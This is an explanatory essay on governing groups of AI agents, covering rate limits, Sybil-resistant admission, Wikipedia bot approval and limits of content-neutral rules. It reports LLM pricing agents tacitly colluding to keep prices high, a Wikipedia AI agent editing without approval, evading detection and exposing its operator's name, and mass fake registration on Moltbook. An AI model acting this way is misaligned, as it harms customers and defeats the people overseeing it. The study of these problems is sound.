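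The prompt that started each session told these agents to act according to their personality file. The result fits the idea that agents follow text when something directs them to it at every step. But Wilson and colleagues gave each personality to only one agent and did not test the same file without that instruction, so the experiment can't show how much the instruction contributed.

Another comparison suggests that the reminder isn't enough by itself. Four more agents on the same model received different operating rules, which the prompt referred to in every session. Two of the agents had to check each action for accuracy, safety and validity before taking it. They wrote 84.5 and 93.2 words on average, while the two that could act freely wrote 89.0 and 66.2. Agents were brief when specifically told to say little, but not when given a general instruction to be careful. An operator who wants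 fewer messages should therefore ask for that directly, preferably with a number.

### Obedience when restraint is costly

An agent loses nothing by keeping replies short, or by posting less on a platform that doesn't reward posting. Most of the evidence from Moltbook therefore concerns instructions that agents had no reason to resist. In some cases the platform's own checklist had created the behaviour. If agents post often because a checklist prompts them to, revising the checklist can reduce posting without any agent giving up a benefit.

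Token posts are the exception, because they can earn something for an agent's owner. An outside service reads the posts and credits tokens to the agent, and the owner can claim them by linking a digital wallet. This is closer to the second payoff table, where each participant gains by using more of the shared space. The written ban on promotion didn't keep cryptocurrency out of the general forum for long. The comparison is only suggestive, since other rules changed in the same week and it is debatable whether every token post counts as promotion.

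Agents could also restrain one another by punishing norm violations, but on Moltbook they rarely did. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. Posts received 19,340 downvotes and about 3.2 million upvotes. The ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes.

Agents also have an incentive to leave punishment to others. An agent that downvotes uses a call to the platform, while any benefit goes to everyone who reads the forum. On Moltbook, a simpler explanation is that the checklist steps described in the study included upvoting but not downvoting. The data can't show which explanation matters more.

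Moltbook is also a poor setting for restraint that depends on agents meeting repeatedly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the two agents responded to each other in only 3.3% of the pairs they examined. Among agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had stopped posting and commenting more than two days before the data ended. An agent that breaks a norm and soon leaves has little reason to fear retaliation.

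### A direct test

In a proper test of restraint, agents would share a resource and do worse on their tasks if they used less of it. Moltbook could run such a test by sending different versions of its checklist to randomly chosen agents. For example, it could compare these arrangements for a limit of 30 requests a minute.

| Arrangement | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| No limit | How much agents use when nothing restrains them |
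| The limit appears in a reference file | Whether agents look up the norm and apply it |
| The limit appears as a step in the checklist | Whether a repeated instruction improves compliance |
| The checklist states the limit and a fine for exceeding it | Whether agents respond to the cost |
| The server refuses the 31st request | How much work agents complete under an enforced limit |

Each group should have its own pool, or agents that keep the norm would leave more for those that don't. The test should also run long enough for owners to notice how their agents perform, because an agent may at first keep a norm that hurts its performance, then stop when its owner rewrites its instructions. The most useful result would be the share of agents in each group that exceed the limit, because an average can hide a few heavy users that do most of the damage. The earlier test in which language models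 shared a limited resource doesn't answer this question, because it measured coordination without comparing ways to impose a limit.

### Combining text and enforcement

An enforced limit blocks an action but doesn't prevent agents from attempting it. The checklist Wilson and colleagues used called for agents to find three posts and comment on them in each session, or about 170 comments a day. When agents reached the platform's rate limits, their sessions continued without producing anything visible. Such sessions still use the owner's tokens and send requests to the server.

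An operator can reduce this waste by also stating the limit in the instructions agents follow and by including the time of the next permitted action in each refusal. An agent with this information can end its session early or do other work.

A written norm is often enough for a convention, such as whether 03/04 means March 4 or April 3 in a shared codebase, because an agent that uses the wrong order soon causes trouble for itself. The operator should enforce a shared quota wherever the system can count the actions, especially when the agents belong to competing owners.

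Even agents with the same owner and no reason to cheat can mishandle locks, as Cursor's agents did, so locks need both a written norm and an enforced limit. Agents can learn how to take a lock from the written instruction, and the file system should reject any change from an agent that doesn't hold one.

Some norms, such as replying only when there is something useful to add, exist only as text because no one can enforce them by counting. For these norms, the Moltbook evidence supports a modest recommendation to put a specific instruction in the steps the agent carries out and then measure whether its behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the operator can use a cruder rule that the server can enforce instead.

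## Who may take part

If a server limits each agent to 30 requests, an agent's owner may be able to register a second agent and send 30 more. How well a per-agent limit works therefore depends on how hard it is to register more agents.

### The price of an identity

Suppose a new identity costs c and allows r actions. Each action then costs c/r, no matter how many identities a party buys. If an account costs one cent and allows 100 posts, a spammer can write a million posts for $100. At $1 per account, the same posts would cost $10,000. Cutting the limit to ten posts per account would make spam ten times as expensive, but it would also restrict every honest participant.

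Most limits renew, so how long an identity lasts also matters. If an identity costs c, allows r actions a day and is removed by the platform after T days, each action costs c/(r·T). Abuse is profitable when an action is worth more than that to the abuser. Suppose a spam comment earns a tenth of a cent and an account may write 20 comments a day. An account earns two cents if the platform removes it after a day, so a fee of three cents can deter spammers. If removal takes 30 days, the account earns 60 cents and the fee has to be higher than that. Fast removal therefore lets the platform charge a lower fee, which honest newcomers pay only once.

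The value of c is the price of the cheapest identity available. If registration costs $5 but stolen accounts sell for 50 cents, c is 50 cents.

### Why one party can pose as many

Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a trusted authority it is practically impossible to make sure that unfamiliar participants in a large network are distinct. He had in mind systems that store copies of a file on several computers in case some fail. If one party poses as all those computers, the copies offer no protection.

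His model assumes conditions that favor the defenders. Every message reaches everyone within a limited time, encryption works, and attackers can't clog the network. But participants know each other only through messages, and no outside party vouches for them. Two parties can therefore prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

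Such a test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with a thousand times that participant's resources can pass as a thousand participants. Everyone must also take the test at the same time, or the attacker can reuse its resources. Suppose a puzzle takes an old phone one minute and a fast server 0.06 seconds. If all participants have to answer within the same minute, the server can pose as 1,000 of them. If newcomers can take the test whenever they arrive, the server can create 1.44 million identities a day.

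Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, q cooperating attackers can admit any number of fake identities. If members test newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can get several identities accepted by presenting a different one to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and ten required to vouch, it can get 100 identities accepted.

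Douceur concludes that the conditions for keeping out fake identities, such as nearly equal resources and tests coordinated across the whole system, are unrealistic at scale. A rate limit can work under weaker conditions, because fake identities only have to require more resources than they are worth. The problem is more serious for systems that count votes or rely on independent copies, where a fixed number of fakes can be enough to take control.

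A trusted authority can help, but it has to make sure that each party gets only one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for doing this. In practice it takes a manual or in-person check, which can be costly and slow. The authority also has to revoke lost and stolen identities.

Some systems implicitly depend on an authority. A service that allows one account per internet address, for example, relies on the organisations that hand out addresses. Douceur warned that unrelated changes to such a mechanism can remove the protection, and gave the example of a privacy feature that made addresses easier to change.

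### Forms of admission

Every way of making identities scarce also costs honest newcomers something.

| Form of admission | Cost to an honest newcomer | How one party can still get many identities |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A few seconds | Run the registration in a loop |
| Named principal | Privacy, and time spent on checks | Use employees, relatives or shell companies |
| Deposit or fee | Money up front | Pay, if abuse earns more |
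| Proof of work | Computing time | Use faster hardware |
| Probation period | Limited use at first | Let many accounts wait at once |
| Vouching | Finding members willing to vouch | Recruit a few dishonest members |
| Approval after a trial | An application and a wait | Behave well until the trial ends |

A deposit is cheaper for honest participants than a fee of the same size, because they get it back. At an interest rate of 5%, a $10 deposit held for a year costs them 50 cents, while an abuser who gets caught loses the full $10. But somebody has to decide who forfeits their deposit, and a newcomer who doesn't have $10 can't enter.

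Proof of work means solving a puzzle that takes a computer a known amount of effort. In Douceur's version, the newcomer searches for numbers that, combined with a random number from the service, produce a code ending in a given number of zeros. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but the service can check an answer almost instantly. Moltbook's maths puzzles instead test ability, and any capable language model can solve them for a script or a person.

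A probation period does little on its own, because a million accounts can wait out the same 24 hours together. Under Moltbook's cap of three posts on the first day, a thousand new accounts may still write 3,000 posts. The wait does give the operator time to notice a sudden wave of registrations, and it is more useful when combined with a cap on newcomers and a price per identity.

Vouching works better if members have something to lose. A platform could make members share their quota with the newcomers they admit. A member who vouched for ten fakes would then divide one quota among eleven accounts and gain no extra quota. But honest newcomers who don't know any members could struggle to get in, because someone would have to give up part of a quota for them.

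### Agent, principal or task

A service can set quotas per agent, per principal or per task. Suppose it can handle 1,000 requests a minute, and one company runs 90 agents while another runs ten. Equal quotas per agent give the first company 900 requests and the second 100. If the first company then expands to 990 agents, its share rises from 90% to 99%. Equal quotas per principal give each company 500 requests, however many agents it runs.

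Quotas per principal remove the incentive to multiply agents, but they give a company with 10,000 employees the same quota as a hobbyist unless it can buy more. The service also needs to know who the principals are, which is difficult when a single provider runs assistants for a million people. The service can either treat the provider as one participant, so that a million users share one quota, or treat each user as a participant and trust the provider's count.

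A quota per task can match the work better, since finding a bug may take fifty times as many calls as booking a table. But unless someone checks, owners can declare as many tasks as they like or split one task into several, so quotas per task suit environments where somebody approves each task in advance.

For most shared services, it makes sense to put the main limit on the principal and set smaller ones for each agent and task. The main limit protects other principals, and the smaller ones stop a single looping agent from using up its principal's whole allowance.

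### Mass registration on Moltbook

Registering an agent on Moltbook took almost no effort. The registration call required no credentials, and human verification came only afterwards. Wiz, a cloud security company that examined the site in its first days, reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the call also had no rate limit, so anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop. By 5 February 2026 the site claimed more than 1.6 million agents.

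Reports of actual mass registration all trace back to Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* cites his post on X, where he said he had registered 500,000 accounts using a single agent. Fortune (2026) reported that he could register a million in minutes. Three days later, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that he had directed his agent to register a million. Wiz gives no figure for his registrations. There is good evidence that mass registration was easy, but the number of accounts he created remains uncertain.

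The uncertainty affects the best-known statistic about the site. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents per owner, and concluded that Moltbook was largely humans operating fleets of bots. If the 1.5 million included Nagli's own registrations, the average for everyone else would be about 59 agents per owner using the lower figure for his registrations, or 29 using the higher one.

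Even those averages probably overstate how many agents each owner had, because most of the registered agents were probably empty accounts, and many may never have had an owner. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 120,811 accounts, about 8% of the 1.5 million registered, posted during the forty days their data covers, and that almost no owner in the data had more than one agent.

Empty accounts could still have weakened Moltbook's limits. If each account got the usual allowance of roughly 100 requests a minute before a human verified it, 500,000 accounts could have sent about 50 million requests a minute. If verification came first, their owner would have needed email addresses and X accounts for them, so the cost of an identity would have depended on what those cost.

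For a short time, anyone could post as any agent on Moltbook without registering, because a database error exposed every agent's secret keys. Wiz discovered the error, and Moltbook closed the last gap just over three hours after Wiz's first message. Until then, c was close to zero regardless of what registration required.

### Bot approval on Wikipedia

As of May 2024, the English Wikipedia's bot policy requires approval for each task a bot performs.

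1. The operator, who should be an editor in good standing, submits a request that says what the bot will do and shows that other editors support it.
2. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, whose members need the community's approval, usually authorises a short trial.
3. The operator reviews the bot's edits during the trial and repairs any mistakes. Other editors can comment.
4. The group approves or declines the task. An approved bot receives a flag on its account that lifts some technical limits.

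Simple, uncontroversial tasks can skip the trial. A completely new task usually needs a new request, and administrators may block unapproved bots without warning. If a bot and its operator are both inactive for two years, the approval expires after a week's notice.

The generally accepted maximum for Wikipedia bots is twenty edits a minute, unless the operator has explicit permission to go faster. Bots in a trial period should run slowly enough for people to review their edits. Operators can make a bot slow down automatically when the servers fall behind.

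Each bot has its own account, which must identify the operator responsible for repairing any damage the bot causes. An operator can run several bots but remains responsible for all of them.

Approval depends on content, because the group has to judge whether a task is harmless and useful. But it makes this judgement only once per task, and editors can then apply the speed limit without reading the edits. This suits a script that fixes redirects, because the script will keep doing the same thing. It suits a language-model agent less well, because a new instruction or a web page the agent reads can change its behaviour after approval.

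Geiger and Halfaker found that real fights between Wikipedia's bots were rare, which is weak evidence that approval works. They had no comparable group of unapproved bots, and the approved bots may have had tasks that rarely clashed.

In March 2026, Wikipedia editors applied the procedure to an AI agent. *TomWikiAssist*, a post on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, describes the agent, which was built with Claude and OpenClaw and edited and created articles. Volunteers who check new articles recognised its writing as machine-generated, and it then admitted that it was an AI agent. Gizmodo reports that editors blocked it for running unapproved bot scripts, and that it acknowledged on its own blog that it hadn't applied for approval.

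The approval rule gave editors clear grounds for the block but didn't help them find the agent. Some editors pointed out that speed limits can't detect an agent that works at a human pace. An agent that makes one edit every ten minutes makes 144 a day, and 200 such accounts would together make as many edits as one bot running at the normal maximum speed. Later that month, editors reported a second suspected agent, which ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses, making its accounts harder to link.

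Wikipedia's editors have since relied more on a rule about content. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports a new guideline that bars text generated by language models from new and existing articles, except for suggested improvements to an editor's own writing. The guideline applies to every account, so editors can remove such text without proving who or what wrote it.

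### Identifying agents in 2026

An identification system may have to establish whether an agent is the same one as before, who is responsible for it, and whether its owner has other identities. Signed requests mainly help the system recognise an agent or operator it has seen before.

1. The operator creates a secret key and publishes a matching public key on its website.
2. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request, including its destination and the time.
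3. The service looks up the public key and checks the signature. If someone has changed the signed parts of the request or sent an old copy, the check fails.

The technical basis is HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 internet standard. In 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops such standards, set up the Web Bot Auth working group to adapt the method to crawlers and agents. That year OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began recognising signed agents. Visa also introduced a protocol for shopping agents based on the same method. But these are early adopters, and in August 2026 Reid and colleagues still counted agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure.

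A signature lets a service give a known operator a higher quota without fear that someone else will use it. It does little against Sybil attacks, because the same operator can create more keys for free and buy another web address for about $10 a year. Signed requests share a limitation that Douceur observed in 2002 in most research on electronic identity, which dealt much more with making identities lasting and hard to forge than with making them distinct.

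Other proposals would tie an agent to its principal. The principal signs a credential specifying which agent may act, what it may do and when the permission ends. A service can then count the agent's actions against the principal's quota, if it can recognise the principal.

Wikipedia's bot policy applies this idea so that other people can see who asked for an edit. When an editor directs someone else's bot to make an edit, the policy recommends OAuth, a common standard for delegating access, so the edit appears under the editor's own account. If the bot uses its own account instead, it must verify the editor's identity and disclose it publicly.

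### Who can admit and exclude

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. The table applies this distinction to admission.

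| Setting | Who can admit an agent | Who can exclude or penalise it |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The organisation | The organisation, which can switch off any agent |
| Federated governance | The shared operator or the members, under agreed rules | The shared operator, as far as the rules allow, and the member that owns the agent |
| Open environment | Each service, for itself | Each service, but only from its own resources |

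A single organisation needs an accurate list of its agents rather than deposits or puzzles, since employees may start new agents without telling anyone. It can require every agent to draw on a budget issued by the organisation, so an unlisted agent can't use any shared resource.

In a federation, each member can answer for its own agents. A marketplace might give every member firm one quota and penalise the firm when its agents break a rule. The firm then has a reason to vet its agents, because admitting them carelessly uses up its own quota. Exclusion is also a serious penalty if the marketplace is valuable. But the members have to agree in advance on who can exclude a firm because, as Reid and colleagues warn, each organisation gives up unilateral control and misaligned incentives cause new failures.

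In an open environment, an excluded agent can go to another service or return under a new name. Individual services still have several defences that don't depend on identity.

A service can cap its total traffic, which protects its servers however many identities one party holds. It can also charge for each action. If a request costs a tenth of a cent, a million requests cost $1,000, whether they come from one account or a million. A party therefore gains nothing by splitting its requests across accounts, although charging favours participants with more money.

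A third option is to put all unknown agents in one pool. A service with capacity for 1,000 requests a minute could reserve 800 for principals it has checked and leave 200 for everyone else. A party with a million fake accounts could use up the 200 but none of the 800. Honest agents in the pool would get worse service, so the service would also need an affordable way for them to leave it.

Agent owners can also protect themselves. For open environments, Reid and colleagues consider restricting an agent's operating scope. For example, a company might let its purchasing agent deal only with suppliers on an approved list. The agent would miss better offers from unknown sellers, but a thousand fake sellers couldn't waste its time.

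### Privacy, exclusion and gatekeepers

Naming principals puts their privacy at risk. The agent on Wikipedia published the full name of its alleged operator. This created a dilemma for editors, because Wikipedia forbids revealing other users' identities and nobody knew whether the name was correct. A central register can also leak. The database error at Moltbook exposed 35,000 email addresses along with the agents' keys.

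The usual reply is that a service needs to know only that somebody can be held responsible, not who it is. An authority could keep the name secret and reveal it only after serious harm. Researchers have also proposed personhood credentials, which let people prove that they are real and have only one account at a service, without saying who they are. These would address Sybil attacks directly, but people could sell or rent out their credentials. If enough of them did so for $5, an attacker could get extra identities at that price.

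Admission rules can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. A $10 deposit is trivial for a company but may be a day's income for someone else, and a person without official documents may fail an identity check. Abusers may overcome both obstacles more easily than honest newcomers, because they expect to earn money from entry.

Operators can reduce this harm by offering several ways in, such as a deposit or a longer probation, and by leaving some activities open to everyone. Wikipedia's bot policy, for example, lets operators run bots without approval in their own user pages and make a few test edits elsewhere, provided they don't cause disruption. Newcomers can therefore learn and build a record before they apply. But abusers can also choose among the ways in, so the easiest one determines how hard it is to get an identity.

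The remaining objection is that whoever controls admission has too much power. A company that runs its own agents and also decides which agents count as legitimate could favour its own or delay a rival's application. Even an honest gatekeeper can mistakenly exclude an agent from thousands of websites if the sites all rely on its list.

Public criteria, open discussion and a right of appeal make such abuse easier to detect. Wikipedia's approval requests, for instance, are open to comment, and its community chooses who decides them. These safeguards take volunteers' time, so an operator admitting thousands of agents an hour could offer them only for disputed cases.

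Competition between gatekeepers would reduce the power of each, but it would also make it easier to get multiple identities. If a service accepts certificates from five authorities that don't compare records, one party can get a certificate from each and claim five quotas. That is still far better than unlimited registration, so a service that can tolerate a few duplicates can accept several authorities. If a few extra identities could swing a vote, however, the authorities need to check for duplicates together.

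## What rules about timing and volume cannot prevent

The first premise behind content-neutral rules is that harm depends on the volume, timing or order of agents' actions. This is sometimes false, so an operator could identify every principal, enforce every limit and still see serious harm.

### Harm at any speed

Suppose one in every 10,000 of an agent's actions is an irreversible mistake, such as deleting a database that has no backup. At 1,000 actions a day, the agent makes such a mistake every ten days on average. A limit of 100 actions a day extends this to 100 days. But the agent also takes ten times as long to do the same work, so it makes as many of these mistakes per completed task as before. The limit helps only if someone uses the extra time to find and fix the cause.

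A rule that requires approval for every deletion works better than a limit on timing or volume. But a rule about the type of action can't catch a harmful email that looks like any other.

False information can also spread under a strict rate limit. Suppose one agent believes a false claim, and every agent that believes it passes it to one new agent a day. After six days 64 agents believe it, and after twenty days more than a million do. If agents may send only one message every two days, the claim reaches eight agents in six days and takes forty days to reach a million.

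The slower spread helps if somebody checks the claim on the sixth day, because only eight agents then need correcting instead of 64. But the correction has to travel under the same limit, so agents further along the chain still act on the false claim for six days before the correction reaches them. Exempting corrections from the limit would help, but identifying them requires reading the messages.

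### Sellers that keep prices high

Pricing is a harder case because each action can look acceptable on its own. Each seller's agent may set a price within its authority and at the permitted time, but customers pay too much if all the agents keep their prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers have no explicit agreement.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. In each round, each agent chose a price, then saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The agents couldn't exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't suggest cooperating with the competitor.

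Each unit cost 1 to supply. At the competitive price of 1.47, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92. When the instructions reminded the agents that lower prices usually lead to more units sold, prices averaged 1.69 in the last fifty rounds. When the instructions stressed profit instead, prices were higher, sometimes above 1.92.

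The demand formula in the experiment shows why an agent might avoid cutting its price.

| Prices | A's profit per round | B's profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| A charges 1.65 and B charges 1.92 | 41.0 | 19.7 |

If both firms charge 1.92, firm A can gain about 7.2 per round by cutting its price to 1.65, but only until firm B responds. If the response starts a price war that brings both prices down to 1.47, each firm earns about 11.5 less per round than before the cut.

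Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the agents' explanations alone, because the researchers changed the text and observed the effect on prices.

The problem persists in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that stressed profit. Prices averaged 1.79, with a median of 1.72. The market was still simple, with two sellers and stable demand, so the figures don't show how much agents would raise prices in a real market.

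Neither a rate limit nor a rule about order would have helped, because each agent already acted exactly once per round and both chose their prices at the same time.

Other features of the market matter more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes similar experiments with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. It calls agents "patient" if their instructions stressed long-term profit and "myopic" if they stressed immediate profit.

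| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one myopic agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Adding a third seller raised prices further, although the agents took longer to coordinate. With five sellers, the agents didn't sustain high prices.

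A marketplace might therefore reduce collusion by admitting more sellers or by limiting how much they can see of each other's past prices. Changing the agents' instructions is less reliable. Two myopic agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiment priced competitively, but when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits, the average price barely changed. The two studies used different models and wording, so it is unclear which result would hold elsewhere.

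### Limiting how often prices may change

Fast pricing can raise prices even without collusion, according to *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019). Brown and MacKay studied allergy drugs at five large online retailers. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

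A two-seller example based on their model shows how speed can have this effect. Suppose the product costs nothing to supply. Each seller sells 1,000 units, minus 1,000 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1,000 for every dollar of its rival's price. If both must set their prices at the same time, each charges $1 and earns $1,000.

Now suppose one seller can respond immediately. If the slow seller charges p dollars, the fast seller earns the most by charging (1 + p)/2 dollars. A price cut wins the slow seller few customers, because the fast seller will also cut its price. The slow seller therefore does best by charging $1.50, and the fast seller responds with $1.25. The slow seller earns $1,125 and the fast one about $1,563. Both earn more than before and customers pay more, even though neither seller has made an agreement or a threat.

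Brown and MacKay estimated that this effect raised average prices at the five retailers by about 5%. The estimate depends on a simplified model and on market shares inferred partly from Google searches, but the mechanism doesn't depend on those figures.

*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) argues that competition law can't solve the problem if the sellers haven't colluded, and proposes rules on when and how firms set prices. One option is to make all sellers set prices at the same time and keep them for a fixed period. Speed then brings no advantage, as in a batch auction, and the price in the two-seller example returns to $1.

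Simultaneous pricing doesn't prevent tacit collusion, since Fish and colleagues' agents colluded even though they set prices simultaneously. Fixing prices for longer might weaken collusion if the agents don't plan far ahead. Suppose each round in that experiment lasts an hour, and an owner judges its agent by the profit of the next 24 hours. If the rival can respond after an hour, a price cut raises profit by 7.2 in the first hour and lowers it by 11.5 in each of the other 23. If prices are fixed for the whole day, the cut raises profit by 7.2 every hour and causes no loss until the next day. An agent that plans a year ahead has good reason to keep its price high in both cases.

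### Rules for petrol stations

Regulators have tried two versions of this idea in fuel markets. In Western Australia, companies must set their fuel prices a day ahead and keep them constant all day. Since 2011, Austria has allowed stations to raise prices only once a day, now at noon, but they can lower them at any time.

Brown and MacKay mention Austria and Australia as places that regulate how often fuel prices change, but their theory suggests that the two rules should work differently. In Western Australia, no station can respond to a rival's price until the next day. In Austria, stations can raise prices only at noon but can cut them at any time, so a station can undercut a rival, or punish a rival's price cut, within minutes. The rival cannot raise its price again until noon, so the rule may make stations more reluctant to start a price war. But predictable prices also make it easier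 for drivers to buy when fuel is cheap, which could increase competition.

Studies of Austria disagree about the effect. *Price Effects of the Austrian Fuel Price Fixing Act* estimated that immediately after the rule began, petrol was 23.4% cheaper and diesel 6.6% cheaper than they would have been without it. The petrol figure is surprisingly large, given that taxes and wholesale costs make up most of the price. Fasoula and Schweikert (2020), in *Price Regulations and Price Adjustment Dynamics*, found that petrol prices followed changes in costs faster after the rule, but this doesn't show whether prices were lower on average.

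Germany introduced a similar rule on 1 April 2026. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared the two weeks before and after the change at about 15,000 stations. Stations' margins over wholesale prices, after taxes, rose by 5 to 6 cents per litre for petrol. For diesel, the estimated rise of 2 to 3 cents was too uncertain to rule out either no change or a rise as large as that for petrol.

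The rule applied to every station from the same day, so the study has no control group, and the Iran war was disrupting fuel markets at the time. Austria's rule also differs in an important way. Germany publishes every station's prices, while Jung and colleagues note that Austria publishes only those of the cheaper half, which gives stations a reason to compete for a place on the list.

Higher margins don't prove that the stations colluded, because a station that can raise its price only at noon may set it high enough to cover any cost increase over the next 24 hours. heise online's *ADAC: Austria model makes refueling more expensive* reports that the German motoring club ADAC blames such a risk surcharge. The rise in petrol margins was largest just after the rule began and then weakened, which would fit a surcharge that shrank as stations became less worried about costs. Data from a longer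 period could help separate the two explanations, because a surcharge should fall when wholesale prices are stable, while collusion could continue.

An operator can't assume that fewer price changes will help customers. A limit on price changes is most likely to lower prices if it stops sellers from raising or cutting prices in response for longer than they plan ahead. It is more likely to help sellers collude if there are only a few of them and they can see each other's prices, raise them at the same known time and punish cuts immediately. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of collusion between learning algorithms depends on timing and on what they can observe.

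### Neutral wording and unequal effects

The German rule applies equally to every station, but it affects drivers differently. Prices are now lowest in the late morning and highest between noon and 4 p.m. Drivers who can choose when to refuel find low prices more easily, while those who have to buy in the afternoon pay more.

Rules for agents can have similarly unequal effects. A one-hour delay hardly affects an agent that compiles a weekly report, but it makes an agent useless to a passenger who has to change a flight that leaves in fifty minutes. A ban on large jobs from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. London time covers the entire working day in London, but office workers in Tokyo hardly notice it because it runs from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. there in winter. As with quotas, equal limits per agent favour principals with many agents.

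The order of votes can determine the result. Suppose nine agents must choose supplier A, B or C, and rank them as follows.

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

When the agents vote on suppliers two at a time, A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. If they vote on one pair first and then compare the winner with the third supplier, the final choice depends entirely on which pair comes first.

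| First vote | Second vote | Supplier chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the supplier, provided they know the agents' preferences. A log would show only that every agent voted once in each round. Setting the order at random prevents anyone from choosing the outcome, but the outcome still depends on the order. If the agents instead voted on all three suppliers at once, A would win with four votes, although five of the nine agents prefer C to A.

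Speaking or voting in turn also gives some positions more power. The first speaker can influence everyone who follows. The last voter knows how the others have voted, so if they are tied 4–4, it can decide the result and may demand something in return for its vote. Rotating the order shares these advantages among the agents over many decisions, but doesn't make a single important decision fair.

An operator can check a log to see whether some principals wait longer or receive more refusals than others. But the log doesn't show how much harm each delay did, which depends on what the agents were trying to do. So an operator can apply a rule without looking at content, but may need to look at content to judge whether the rule is fair.

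### Sharing information about decisions

Some groups fail because their members lack information, and spacing out their actions doesn't supply it. The Beer Game, a supply-chain exercise, is a standard example. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each see their own stock and the orders they receive, but not what customers are buying.

Suppose a shop's sales rise from four crates a week to eight. The shop orders twelve, with eight to cover sales and four to rebuild its stock. The wholesaler can't tell which crates are for which purpose. If it treats all twelve as demand and adds the increase of eight over the shop's usual order, it orders 20. By the same rule, the distributor orders 36 and the manufacturer makes 68. No one ordered more than once that week, so a limit of one order a week would not have helped. A cap on order size would contain the surge, but it could also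 delay a justified increase.

*Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, October 2025) proposes that agents tell each other how their decisions would change if conditions changed, and calls these statements sensitivities. The protocol repeats the following steps.

1. Each agent receives its neighbours' decisions and sensitivities.
2. It makes its own decision and writes its own sensitivity. For example, it might order 120 units and state that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%.
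3. Software running alongside the agent combines the neighbours' sensitivities and updates shared planning figures, such as a target stock level. These figures guide the agent's next decision.
4. If the whole group needs a common proposal, such as a price or a meeting time, the software takes the median of the agents' figures.

In a 20-round Beer Game in which customer demand doubled in the fourth round, agents using this protocol had total costs of $4,251, compared with $7,300 for agents that shared only their decisions and reasoning. Orders settled within three or four rounds instead of ten or more.

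A version that shared sensitivities as numbers instead of text cost $4,680, so numbers alone achieved most of the saving. This is encouraging for content-neutral rules, because software can combine numbers without interpreting what agents write. A later article by the protocol's lead author, *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026), estimates that a central controller with complete information could reduce the cost further, to $2,619.

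The researchers also tested the protocol in Fishbanks, a game in which fishing companies share a stock of fish. Each company earns more in the short run by sending out more boats, but together they can exhaust the stock. With twelve agents over eight seasons, the protocol kept the stock above a critical level for two seasons longer, but the stock still collapsed.

Chopra's later article reports a different version with six agents and 35 rounds. The groups with and without the protocol both quickly reduced the stock from about 2,500 fish to under 200. The stock then recovered to 701 with the protocol but stayed low, at 29, without it. The agents using the protocol also earned more in total, $44,100 compared with $25,324. Better information therefore helped the agents recover from overfishing but didn't prevent it.

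These results come from the people who built the protocol. The 2025 tests used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, with only three to five trials per setup. Chopra and colleagues also assume agents cooperate and don't act maliciously, and leave protection against false sensitivities to future work. In the fishing game, an agent could profit by promising to hold back if others did, then sending out all its boats.

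Shared information and enforced limits could work together. If the stock grows by 200 fish a season, a total catch limit of 200, enforced by the environment, keeps it stable even if agents break their promises. Setting that limit requires knowing how fast the stock is growing, and agents can supply some of that information. The experiments didn't test this combination.

Sharing intentions can also do harm. Among fishers, "I will hold back if you do" can save a fishery, but between competing sellers it is an offer to keep prices high. Both groups restrain themselves for their own benefit, but higher prices harm customers, who have no say in the exchange. A rule based only on the timing and number of messages can't separate the two cases.

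### Beyond the official channel

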